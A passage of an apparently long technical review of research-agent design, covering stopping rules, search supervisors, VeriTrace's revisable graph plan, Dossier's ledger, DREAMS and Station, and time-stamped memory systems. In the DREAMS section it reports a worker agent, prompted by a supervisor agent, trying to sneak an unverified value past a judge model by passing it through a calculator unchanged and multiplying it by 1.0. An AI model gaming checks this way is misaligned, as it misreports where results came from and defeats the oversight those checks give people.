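| Without outline reflection | 3.94 | 70.8% | 281 | 42 |
| Without any outline | 3.80 | 67.3% | 255 | 40 |

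Without the criteria, the agents made 31% fewer search calls and coverage fell, which fits the claim that they had been stopping too early. This doesn't show whether the criteria led to better searches or only to more of them. The sequential version made 15% more calls than the full system and still scored lower, so more searches don't guarantee better coverage. However, that version also passed all earlier results to every step, and the clutter may have hurt it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the last two rows each remove a single component or also leave out the finishing criteria. If the removals are cumulative, outline reflection accounts for only 0.08 of the drop in coverage.

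The benefit also depends on the underlying model. On DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research tasks, a single-agent version of the system raised GPT-4.1's score from 29.3 to 47.0, but GPT-5.1's only from 51.5 to 53.4. GPT-5.1 apparently already did much of what the structure was meant to enforce.

### Searches that add nothing

Agents stop both too early and too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found agents stopping too late when they followed six of them through the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. This test uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people have marked which ones help to answer each question. The researchers could therefore tell whether each search and the page visits that followed it had found anything new and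 useful.

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the searches had not. Useful documents mostly turned up early. After 25 searches, the share of questions for which an agent had found at least one decisive document was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final level. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes an agent forced to stop would still have given the answer it reached later.

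The failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the successful ones, and in about half to two thirds of them the agent never found a decisive document. Stopping these runs sooner would save money but wouldn't produce a right answer. Where some agents had found a decisive document and others had not, those with the document answered correctly 73.8% of the time and those without it 2.2%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend trying a new line of search when searches stop yielding much before the agent has the evidence, and stopping when this happens afterwards. They could tell the two situations apart because they had the relevance labels. A supervisor doesn't have these labels, so it has to guess, and its best guide is a list of requirements.

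Soudani and colleagues built an outside controller that makes this choice. After each search, it checks the coverage score, the share of documents that are new, how much the latest query differs from the previous one, and whether the query has drifted from the question. It then lets the agent continue, stops it, or intervenes by calling a model that explains why the search is stuck and writes a very different query.

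On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller cut searches by 14 on average across seven agents and raised accuracy by about three points. The controller ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some weaker agents may have improved only because a stronger model was helping them. WebWeaver gives a cleaner comparison because it ran on the same model as the controller. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.3%, while its searches fell from 75 to 51 per question. For one agent that tended to stop too early, the controller increased the number of searches.

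### Leaving the decision to the agent

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) argue that the agent should not decide for itself when it has finished. Their agent does scientific modelling, not web research, and tries to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. After the agent completes an evaluation, an outside program sends a summary to a judge, which is a separate call to the same language model. The program can then leave the agent alone, send it a correction or reopen a run that the agent has declared finished.

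In one run, the program rejected an apparently finished result and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent found nothing better and kept the original model. In another, the program blocked the agent from stopping at a candidate whose improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers had first tried adding a paragraph to the prompt, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass. This is a weak test of prompting, because the paragraph contained an instruction to borrow mechanisms from other fields but none about when to stop. Srinivasan and Paragiri also point out that a prompt has no effect after the agent has ended its run, and better wording would not change that.

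The paper's clearest result comes from a single run, in which two candidates had almost the same overall score, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring one had become much worse at predicting fires in northern forests, where its regional score fell by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The judge looked at the regions separately and rejected the higher-scoring candidate. Similarly, a supervisor checking coverage needs to see the individual items as well as the average, because nine well-supported items and one empty one still average 0.9.

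Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit stopping rule in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents questions and a small search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The agents whose judgements they recorded recognised the failing tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions and mostly kept searching on the rest. When the prompt told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row, they followed the rule partly or not at all.

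The rule worked when the program running the agent enforced it by removing every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 gained about two points, which could be chance. Some models improved about as much when they were told their budget, but smaller models then tended to search until the deadline. The threshold of five suited this experiment, in which a failing tool recovered after at most three bad results if it recovered at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rule can make an agent give up just before a slower source recovers.

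### "Not found yet" and "does not exist"

Suppose the supervisor has ordered three searches for the reason Orrin Ferries ended its night route, and all have failed. The company may never have given a reason, or the agent may have looked in the wrong places. The memory looks the same either way, with the item on the list left empty. More failed searches would be stronger evidence that the reason isn't public, but only if they cover places where it would probably appear.

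*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this difficulty. Many of its 900 questions ask for a complete set, such as all countries that meet certain conditions on population, life expectancy and vaccination, without telling the agent how many items the set contains. In the results published with the test, the best system, Gemini Deep Research Agent, answered 66.1% of the questions exactly right. For another 10.3% it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and for about 13.7% it found only some of the correct items. Newer models may do better, but there is a tradeoff between the two kinds of error, because a longer search finds more of the correct items and also more false ones. The scores don't show how many errors come from stopping at the wrong time, because Gupta and colleagues grade only the final answer.

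A failed search supports the answer "it does not exist" only if the source covers everything the question asks about. A complete index of a conference's papers can show that no title contains a given phrase, but the top 20 search results cannot. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether three fairly small models make this distinction. When the type of source merely implied that a list was complete, the models answered correctly at least 82% of the time. When it implied that the list was partial, they correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time and usually said "no" instead. Better prompts often reduced one kind of error but increased another. Telling one model to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%.

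It helps if the memory records how each search failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes four labels for required evidence: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale. For the night route, the record might look like this.

| Where the agent looked | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete archive of company announcements | Empty match | The company did not announce a reason |
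| First 20 results of a web search | Empty match | Very little |
| Local newspaper's archive, which timed out | Lookup error | Try again |
| Timetable page from 2018 | Stale | Look for a newer page |

Even the complete archive doesn't show whether a manager explained the decision in an interview. The labels would still prevent some obvious mistakes. In one DeepSearchQA run, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held the data it needed, couldn't open it, and stopped. A supervisor that saw the label "lookup error" could have sent GPT-5 Pro to another source. Gemini's agent tried another source on the same question and partly succeeded.

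*GroundEval* (2026) applies a similar standard to the agent's behaviour. When the right answer is that something did not happen, the agent must also have checked the places where a record would be if it had. The test can enforce this because it runs on a known set of systems. On the open web, the supervisor has to decide which places the agent needs to check.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks they could not complete without outside help. When the agents got a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. For a research agent, the equivalent would be an entry such as "no reason found; newspaper archive not checked", which lets it stop searching without presenting the gap as a finding.

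### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A supervisor can use a written list to find items that lack evidence, but not to find questions that the list omits. The user would probably want to know if another operator took over Orrin's night route. But nobody asked whether the route still exists under another name, so a supervisor could find evidence for every item on the list and stop without raising the question.

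Choubey and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote the questions for grading their win-cards. They began with 90 questions based on expert knowledge and company data, and added 83 that a language model had drawn from existing research reports. Three experienced account executives then reviewed all 173. All three agreed that 104 were relevant, and they suggested missing questions, which added 20 more after duplicates were removed. About one in six of the final 124 questions had therefore been missing from both original sets. A list can also include too much, since a supervisor given the 69 rejected questions would order searches that at least one executive considered irrelevant.

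The experiments by Soudani and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list can also end a search too soon. On BrowseComp-Plus, where people wrote the requirements, all four agents in the published comparison searched slightly more and found more of the relevant documents when the controller used the list, although accuracy rose for only two. On two other datasets, where a model wrote the requirements, every agent searched less and found fewer relevant documents when the controller used the list. For one agent, the number of searches on a set of news questions fell from 34 to 21, and the share of relevant documents found fell from 55.6% to 47.9%. The model's lists were probably too short or too easy to satisfy, so the controller treated the work as complete. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't compare human and model lists for the same questions.

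*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a rule that lets an agent finish only if every required claim has recorded evidence from which a program can recompute the claimed value. In 288 artificial cases, the rule allowed no unsafe endings, while the core of an existing critic allowed 252. But even this strict rule checks only the claims on the list, so it cannot detect a required claim that was left off, and the recorded evidence may itself be wrong.

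The list could grow during the search instead. RhinoInsight updates its outline as evidence arrives, so an article about the new operator could lead to a new section. Choubey and colleagues' system compares its progress with the original outline, which keeps the work on topic but makes it harder for an unexpected finding to change the task. VeriTrace goes further and revises the plan when findings depart from it. Even then, the agent has to find evidence that suggests the missing requirement, and it may never do so if it only searches for what is on its list.

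## VeriTrace: revising the plan when findings depart from it

A plan can have the wrong structure, in which case filling its gaps does little good. Suppose the agent researching Orrin Ferries plans to search the company's announcements for the reason the night route ended. If Maren Holdings already owned the company by then, the decision may have been Maren's, and the agent should search Maren's announcements instead. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that can revise its plan in this way. The system keeps its memory as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. It also stores the questions still to investigate on these relations, so a change to the graph changes the plan.

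### How the graph works

Each node stands for a concept, such as the owner of Orrin Ferries. It stores what the agent has found, any contradictions, and the criteria the findings don't yet meet. An edge from one node to another stores a question, such as how the owner influenced the choice of routes, along with a record of the searches already tried. The system allows three attempts per edge.

A planner reads a summary of the graph and then orders searches or proposes a change to the graph's structure. Searchers run the searches, and a reader extracts findings from each page, supporting each with an exact quotation. A graph manager adds the findings to the graph. The manager and the planner share the work of a supervisor, since the manager checks what the agent has found and the planner decides how to respond. In the main experiments, both run on the same backbone model as the searchers.

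Program code prevents the planner from finishing until every node has at least one finding, but one finding may still leave most of a node's criteria unmet. The planner's instructions also require it to search or remove every edge it hasn't tried, though no code checks that it does.

### One finding through three loops

Zhao and colleagues publish the log of a run on how the world's wealthiest governments invest. The initial graph had a node for the list of governments, with edges to one node for how these governments manage their wealth and another for how they allocate it. The first search, for a ranking, returned 13 findings, including that NBIM, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, manages $2.1 trillion.

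The finding first went through *interpretive update*. In this loop, the manager compares each finding with the node's criteria and earlier findings, and decides whether it meets a criterion, repeats or contradicts an earlier finding, or is unexpected. It drops repeats. For a contradiction, it records both claims, which one it prefers and why. Here the manager listed NBIM among the entities it had found, next to the countries with the largest economies, and noted that the sources differed on whether a government's wealth means the size of the economy or the assets the government owns.

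The next loop, *deviation feedback*, measures how far the search results fall short of what the planner asked for. The reader rates every page from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which the system combines into two scores:

fit = 0.30 × currency + 0.70 × relevance

credibility = 0.40 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose

The purpose score is high for pages that aim to inform and low for those that promote something. A page that describes useful data without showing it scores at most 2 for relevance. The system averages the scores over a node's pages, and the planner uses the averages to choose its next search, checking these conditions in order.

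| Condition | Strategy | Next search |
|---|---|---|
| A page is behind a paywall, login or similar barrier | Substitute | Try a more accessible type of source |
| Fit and credibility are both at least 3.5 | Exploit | Ask a narrower question of similar sources |
| Only fit is at least 3.5 | Verify | Check the same point in more authoritative sources |
| Fit is below 3.5, but something useful and unexpected turned up | Pivot | Follow the unexpected finding |
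| None of the above | Explore | Use broader keywords or another language |

This diagnosis is more specific than "information missing", and it leads to a different order in each case. However, the first condition looks too sensitive, because a single blocked page triggers it even when the other pages were good.

The pages from the first search scored 3.6 for fit and 3.7 for credibility, which called for *exploit*. But the evidence was grouped by investor, which did not match the graph's division of the question by topic. The planner found that reports on NBIM covered both how the fund operates and what it invests in, and that no source covered either topic for all the governments.

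This led to *schema revision*, the loop that changes the structure of the graph. The planner can split a concept into specific cases, add a concept, remove one, regroup the graph around different concepts, or correct a premise that later questions depend on. Orrin Ferries would need this last operation if Maren turned out to have made the decision. In the logged run, the planner split the list of governments into four investors: NBIM, China's state funds, Japan's pension fund and the US federal investment system. The manager removed the two topic nodes and moved their criteria to the new nodes. Four searches could now replace eight, and the NBIM finding stayed in memory.

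Zhao and colleagues describe revision as a response to accumulated deviations, but in this run the planner revised the plan after one fairly successful search. It did so because of what it inferred from how the sources were organised, not because of the scores, so the decision depended on the model's judgement more than the formulas suggest.

The end of the run also shows how that judgement can fail. The search on NBIM scored well, so the planner ordered a narrower one for the numerical thresholds in the fund's ethical rules. It later decided to finish, partly because it judged that NBIM's rules for excluding coal companies were qualitative and had no threshold. Yet the final report states that NBIM may exclude companies that get more than 30% of their revenue from coal, and cites the fund's own guidelines, which the narrower search had already retrieved. The mistake did no harm here because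 the writer draws on the stored quotations, but if the threshold had not yet been found, the same mistake would have ended the search for it.

### Results with the backbone held fixed

Zhao and colleagues ran VeriTrace and three other systems on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. On DeepResearch Bench, a language model compares each report with one written by an expert, and a score of 50 means it rated the two equally good. On DeepConsult, each report is again compared with one from OpenAI Deep Research.

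| System | Overall | Insight | Comprehensiveness | DeepConsult wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher | 48.03 | 47.05 | 47.83 | 72.8% |
| Enterprise-DR | 49.16 | 50.17 | 47.82 | 64.7% |
| WebWeaver | 50.77 | 51.30 | 51.83 | 75.2% |
| VeriTrace | 52.60 | 56.12 | 51.51 | 81.1% |

VeriTrace scores 1.83 points higher overall on DeepResearch Bench than WebWeaver, the strongest rival. Both scores are averages of three runs whose overall scores varied by only about 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Most of it comes from insight, the quality of the analysis, where VeriTrace leads by 4.82 points. Its reports cover no more ground than WebWeaver's. Four PhD-level annotators compared reports on 20 of the questions without knowing which system wrote which. They also preferred VeriTrace, most strongly for insight.

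Holding the backbone fixed matters because a different backbone can change which system ranks higher. FS-Researcher had scored 53.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly six points more than with Qwen3.5-27B, so a comparison of published scores would have put it ahead of VeriTrace running on the smaller Qwen model.

These scores rate the quality of a report and do not count false statements. VeriTrace's citation accuracy, measured separately, was 68.5% with this backbone. WebWeaver's published figure is 78.3%, but with a larger model. The results therefore support the claim that VeriTrace writes more insightful reports, but give much less reason to think its reports contain fewer errors.

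### What each loop contributes

Zhao and colleagues then removed the loops one at a time and also tested a version that replaced the graph with a flat list of topics. The last column covers the 9 to 11 questions where the full system split, regrouped or corrected its graph in at least two of three runs.

| Removed | Change in overall score | Searches, relative to full system | Finished within 90 minutes | Change on questions that usually led to revision |
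|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation feedback | −1.96 | 1.22× | 86 of 100 | −1.37 |
| Schema revision | −1.36 | 0.98× | 96 of 100 | −4.61 |
| Interpretive update | −1.83 | 0.41× | 99 of 99 | −4.87 |
| Graph structure | −1.20 | 1.14× | 99 of 99 | −2.98 |
| All four | −2.81 | 0.54× | 100 of 100 | −4.73 |

Without deviation feedback, the system ran 22% more searches, and its reports scored 1.96 points lower on the 86 questions it finished. That figure excludes the 14 questions it failed to finish. The planner still had the list of unmet criteria but not the reason the last search had failed, and it tended to repeat similar searches until time ran out. The TimelineReasoner experiments lacked a control agent that searched more with a poorer diagnosis. This version of VeriTrace comes close to that control, and its results suggest that the diagnosis is itself useful. However, this version also stopped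 looking for unexpected findings, which may account for some of the loss.

Removing interpretive update instead cut the number of searches by more than half. The manager no longer tracked which criteria were unmet, so the planner underestimated what was missing and stopped searching early.

The evidence for schema revision is harder to interpret. Removing it lowered the score by 4.61 points on the questions in the last column, which Zhao and colleagues describe as harder and more prone to error. But the full system's behaviour determines which questions fall in this group, and only nine of them were scored for this ablation. The version without schema revision also lost 0.92 points on 72 questions for which the full system had never revised the schema. The missing revisions can hardly explain this loss, which makes up about half of the total. Some of the overall drop of 1.36 points probably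 has another cause, such as variation between runs or the changed prompts.

A stronger model also needed the revisions less. With Qwen3.5-Plus, removing them cost 1.43 points on the same group of questions.

On the questions that usually led to revision, the flat list did better than a graph the planner couldn't fully revise, which counts against simply giving an agent a more elaborate memory. Zhao and colleagues explain that a small model sometimes gets the relations between concepts wrong, and the error then spreads along the graph's edges, which a list doesn't have. The comparison is tentative because it covers so few questions, but it fits the idea that a structured plan needs a way to repair its structure.

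### How much comes from the memory itself

VeriTrace's supervision depends on its memory. Judging by the TimelineReasoner ablation, a well-organised memory might account for much of the gain that papers attribute to supervision. *Dossier* (Chabra, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question.

Dossier stores its findings in a ledger and labels each one verified, corroborated, unverified, contradicted or a hypothesis. In every round, a step called gap analysis merges the new findings into the ledger, identifies what is still missing and writes as many as five queries. Separate branches run the queries and extract findings without seeing each other's results. In one run, the system was trying to identify an actor from several clues, and the ledger recorded that no source confirmed that his girlfriend had played volleyball. The next round searched for that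 confirmation. Gap analysis is thus a supervisor in the sense used here, although it also updates the ledger.

On 400 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Dossier with GPT-5-mini answered 75.1% correctly. ReAct, a basic agent design that adds each result to one long history, answered 53.9% correctly. Both could make up to 100 model calls, but ReAct typically stopped after 11 and Dossier made 68. The extra work doesn't explain the whole difference, since Dossier also led by a wide margin when Chabra and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of input tokens.

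They also built up the system step by step, using the smaller model GPT-oss-20B and 100 questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with optimised prompts | 32% | 43.0% |
| Ledger and gap analysis, one branch | 39% | 43.5% |
| Ledger and gap analysis, five branches | 51% | 61.3% |
| The same, with a search model trained to use the ledger | 64% | 64.4% |

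The ledger and gap analysis together added 7 of the 32 points. Branching added 12 and the trained search model 13. On 100 questions, a difference of 7 points could be due to chance. Some of the gain from branching may come from the extra model calls, since a version with five branches makes about five times as many as a version with one.

The documents found hardly changed with the 7-point gain, so if the gain is real, the agent was making better use of the same evidence. Two other results support this. Five independent ReAct agents with GPT-5-mini found more of the relevant documents than Dossier, 84.0% against 76.0%, but answered only 65.2% of the questions correctly, even though Chabra and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any one of the five was right. When Dossier ran without optimised prompts, its ledger turned into loosely structured notes and its accuracy fell from 64% to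 54%, but it found the same share of relevant documents.

This suggests that much of the benefit comes from organizing and reconciling findings, and less from directing the agent to better searches. VeriTrace's ablations are more even, with a loss of 1.83 points without interpretation of the findings and 1.96 without diagnosis of the searches. Neither paper fully separates the effects of memory and supervision. Dossier's experiment adds the ledger and gap analysis in the same step, and no version keeps the ledger but lets the agent choose its next query without the gap analysis.

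### Checking every change to the plan

In VeriTrace, a revision can't delete a concept that the user named, and it can't discard findings, with a minor exception for irrelevant entries. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts tighter controls on the plan itself. The system simulates materials, and its planning supervisor can insert, modify or delete steps as results come in. Before accepting a change, the program checks that the agent assigned to the step exists and has the tool the step requires. If the step ends in a report, the plan must also list the quantities the report will contain. Afterwards the program confirms that the agent used the tool, and that every listed quantity appears in the report and matches a recorded result.

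These checks catch steps that no agent could carry out and results that no tool produced, but not steps that are bad ideas. In a study of how carbon monoxide binds to platinum, the agents had to find a high enough value for a setting that controls the accuracy of the calculation. The results had still not settled at 80, the highest value they tried, so the selection tool gave no recommendation. The worker agent tried to register 80 anyway by passing it through the calculator unchanged, but a judge model rejected this. At the supervisor's suggestion, the worker then multiplied 80 by 1.0, and the judge rejected that too. The supervisor then postponed the report and carried on with 80 as a provisional value.

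A judge later warned that nobody had shown the value to be adequate, and the supervisor responded with a wider test, which led to a value of 95. The plan improved because a separate model checked where the numbers came from. Checks on the plan's form would have allowed the earlier course of action.

Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a reduced version that lacked these judges and the other checks on values. On the platinum problem, the reduced version completed 81% of the essential steps correctly. The full system completed all of them but used about 13 times as many input tokens. The reduced version's errors partly cancelled out, so both answers were within 0.2% of a human expert's. Wang and colleagues did not remove the checks on plan changes separately, so the experiment doesn't show what those checks contribute.

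### Holding agents to a direction

Station takes nearly the opposite approach to VeriTrace. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes it as an environment in which six agents choose their own research questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Time passes in ticks, and every agent acts once per tick. Du and Chung were concerned that agents would abandon hard questions for easy ones, so they added a Supervisor. Each agent sends the Supervisor a proposal and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on the agent regularly and has instructions to reject almost any request to change direction early, even after negative results. It is not allowed to suggest directions itself, so it enforces a plan without looking for gaps in the memory.

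A second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its work as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes the review, whatever model the agent normally uses. For one of the prompts, the agent checks whether it is hopping between directions or stuck in a futile one, and draws up a policy for when to switch.

Du and Chung tested the two mechanisms on a task based on a published paper, whose results they withheld from the agents. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the paper's findings with both mechanisms and 57.9% without them. The average time an agent spent on one direction was 55.5 ticks with the mechanisms and 67.0 without. Each figure is an average of three runs on this one task. Because Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, the effect of the Supervisor alone is unknown.

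Persistence may not explain the whole gain. The longer projects result partly from the 60-tick rule itself, and agents without the rule already stayed with a direction for almost that long. In one case that Du and Chung describe, Meta Reflection helped by changing an agent's focus. The agent had been studying how a game-playing system represents walls, which had little to do with the main question of whether the system plans ahead. After the review, it applied the same method to the boxes that the system has to move.

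Commitment can also hold an agent to a poor choice. The Supervisor has instructions to approve most initial proposals. When an author of the original paper rated 24 proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, 75% got a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dealt with minor details. An agent with such a proposal would have to spend 60 ticks on it.

### When to change course

An agent that revises its plan too readily may drop a sound question after a few bad searches or rebuild the plan around one misleading page, while one that revises too late keeps searching on a false premise. VeriTrace and Station differ in how readily they revise a plan, partly because their agents do different work. A failed experiment is often weak evidence against a research direction, so it makes sense for Station to require another attempt. In a web search, a single reliable document can overturn a premise,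 so waiting to revise the plan would waste searches.

The reason for revising a plan probably matters more than how long the agent has waited. If the agent learns that Maren Holdings controlled Orrin Ferries when the night route ended, it should revise the plan at once. If three searches for why the route ended find nothing, it should look elsewhere but keep the question. VeriTrace applies a similar rule to deletions: its manager does not remove a concept just because searching for it has been difficult. For other revisions, VeriTrace treats repeated failure on an edge as a sign that the plan may be wrong, whereas Station's Supervisor would usually tell the agent to carry on.

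VeriTrace's decisions to revise are not very consistent. Over three runs of 100 questions, 26 questions led to a split, regrouping or correction at least once, and 15 of those did so in only one run. Some of this variation is reasonable because different searches return different evidence, but it also means that whether an agent rethinks its plan can depend on chance. Neither paper tests other settings for the limit of three attempts or the commitment of 60 ticks, so we don't know how long an agent should persist.

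## Outdated facts and missing details in stored memory

An agent can abandon a false premise only if something shows that it no longer holds, and undated notes rarely do. "Ana Lind is chief executive" and "Tomas Berg is chief executive" could reflect a handover, a mistake or two people sharing the job. A supervisor that reads only these two notes cannot tell which, because it needs to know when each fact was true to detect a temporal contradiction.

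### When a fact was true and when the agent recorded it

Database designers distinguish valid time, the period in which a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when the system recorded it. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) uses both in a memory service for AI agents. Each fact has four timestamps, for when it started and stopped being true and when the system created and retired its record. When a language model flags a new fact as contradicting an old one, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date but keeps the old record.

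Suppose the agent researching Orrin Ferries reads the company's announcement about Lind at 10:05 and the newspaper article about Berg at 10:20. Its memory would then look like this.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Lind is chief executive | March 2019 | June 2023 | 10:05 | 10:20 |
| Tomas Berg is chief executive | June 2023 | No end date | 10:20 | |

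The agent can still say who ran the company in 2021, which it could not do if it had overwritten Lind's name.

Until 10:20, Lind's record had no end date either, so the two periods overlapped from June 2023 onwards. Ordinary program code can find such an overlap. If one fact holds from *s*₁ to *e*₁ and another from *s*₂ to *e*₂, the periods overlap when

*s*₁ < *e*₂ and *s*₂ < *e*₁

Deciding whether the overlap is a contradiction takes judgement, because some companies have two chief executives. The test also needs dates, and a program can miss a contradiction without them. The note on Maren Holdings has no dates, so a program cannot compare it with another claim about who owns the company.

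Dates are harder to establish from web pages, because a page often describes something that happened earlier or will happen later. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that separates the date on which someone mentions an event from the date of the event itself, so that "last Friday" becomes a calendar date. This could matter for Orrin Ferries, because the newspaper may have announced Berg's appointment before it took effect, in which case the agent has recorded the wrong start date.

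When two facts conflict, Zep gives priority to the one it received most recently. That suits a conversation, where a user's latest remark is usually the most up to date. But a research agent reads its sources in no particular order and may open a 2019 article after a 2023 one, so it has to order facts by when they were true.

### Why old facts need a mark

A model may use an outdated fact even when the prompt also contains its replacement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on 74 questions. Each question came with four numbered statements, and the models were told that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy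 fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of age alone, because often the obsolete fact was true in the real world and the update was invented. One update changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd, so a model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have been relying on its training. Larger models may also be better at ignoring obsolete facts. Still, the result is a reason for a supervisor to mark superseded facts, as well as check that memory contains the newest ones.

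*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested a stricter remedy on questions about changing software. With ordinary retrieval, a model that had to answer gave an outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. When fixed rules removed outdated values before retrieval, the rate was 0% to 3%. Versions that used the similarity between two statements to decide whether one had replaced the other did much worse.

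Hiding old facts can leave out needed information when the question is about the past. The user wants to know who has run Orrin Ferries since 2019, so an agent that could no longer see Lind's record would have a new coverage gap. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, also found that some agents used current figures for questions that set an earlier cutoff date. A safer design keeps the old fact with its dates and retrieves the version that was true in the period the question covers. The memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) implements the first part of this design. It marks contradicted facts as invalid but never deletes them, and it keeps their history.

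### Conflicts that should stay open

Dates do not settle every disagreement. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, built a test of whether AI assistants can tell apart related memories that differ for different reasons. One set of memories gives the number of trophies won by the clubs of SD Crvena zvezda, a Serbian sports society:

- 854 as of 1 June 2024
- 858 as of 1 August 2024
- 870 as of 1 December 2024

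All three are true on their dates, so the assistant only has to pick the right one. In another set, a user called Amara says she prefers reusable bags for grocery trips, but also that she never brings them and always uses disposable ones. Neither statement has a date or condition that would reconcile them. The assistant should recognise the conflict and ask Amara, and it fails the question if it silently picks one statement.

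Even in this test, it is sometimes hard to tell an update from a conflict. In another example, one memory records that a user called Bonita prefers Japanese minimalist interiors for her apartment, and a second records that she no longer wants them and now prefers a maximalist vintage style. Wang and colleagues count this as a conflict to raise with her. But the words "no longer" and "now" make the second memory look more like an ordinary change of mind, which a memory like Zep's would resolve by closing the old record.

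Real contradictions were much harder for the assistants than dated changes. When GPT-5.4 received exactly the conversations it needed, it correctly answered 95.5% of questions about dated changes but only 68.7% of those about contradictions. The best stand-alone memory system, working from its own records, scored 50.4% on contradictions. In a smaller trial with one user's history, GPT-5.4 handled 63.9% of contradictions correctly with general guidance and 80.6% when the prompt also told it to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. TimelineReasoner's three checks do not include that instruction.

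Keeping the original conversations also seemed to help. The two systems that best preserved the needed information stored the raw text alongside their summaries. For a research agent, this would mean saving the passage behind each note, since a summary can omit the word that explains a conflict.

A research agent usually cannot ask a source to clarify a claim. It can label both claims as disputed, order a search, and report the disagreement if the search doesn't resolve it. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) includes a similar instruction to record a conflict before trying to fix it. AIA Forecaster applies a similar idea to disagreements between parallel runs. In the Orrin Ferries example, the trade website describes the latest event and may also be the last page the agent read, so either simple rule would record Lind as back in office based on what may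 be an outdated job title.

### StateAuditor: starting from the stored facts

An agent may keep relying on a fact even after correctly marking it as outdated. *STALE* (2026), a test for assistants with personal memory, measures this with 400 scenarios in which something about a user changes without anyone saying so directly. For example, a user who once lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Austin. Each scenario has three questions: one asks about the change, one wrongly assumes the old fact, and one is an open request, such as for weekend ideas, that doesn't mention the new fact but should be answered with it in mind. A prototype published with the test correctly answered 91% of the questions about the change but only 32% of the open requests.

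Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, present StateAuditor, which checks an assistant's draft answer before the user sees it. The usual method is to list the claims a draft makes or assumes and compare each with memory. If the draft recommends a walk along a particular Seattle waterfront without naming the city, the list may contain nothing about where the user lives to compare with memory.

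StateAuditor adds a second pass that starts from the stored facts. It builds a timeline of each attribute with its previous and current values, and asks of each one whether the draft fits the current value. Sun and He define dependence by a thought experiment: a draft depends on an attribute if changing the attribute's value would change the substance of the draft. Let Dep(*d*) be everything on which draft *d* depends, and *C* the attributes that have changed. The auditor is looking for the attributes in both sets:

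Dep(*d*) ∩ *C*

An audit that starts from the draft can find only the dependencies visible in the draft's wording. An audit that starts from *C* avoids this limit, but the auditor still has to notice the change, and a language model estimates the dependence without running the thought experiment.

The auditor labels each premise valid, stale or unknown. A stale premise leads to a rewrite with the current value, and an unknown premise leads to an answer followed by a question to the user.

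### What the audit found and missed

Sun and He first tested StateAuditor with ideal memory, giving it only the conversations relevant to each scenario. Accuracy rose from 28.3% without an audit to 67.3% with both passes. On open requests, the pass that started from stored facts corrected 135 of 400 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, while auditing from the draft alone made almost no difference.

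They also measured how often an auditor running on GPT-5.5 and starting from the draft found outdated premises. It found 88% of them when the question was about the change, all of them when the question assumed the old fact, and 38% on open requests, which depended on the old fact without stating it. Giving the auditor worked examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the rate on open requests to 13%.

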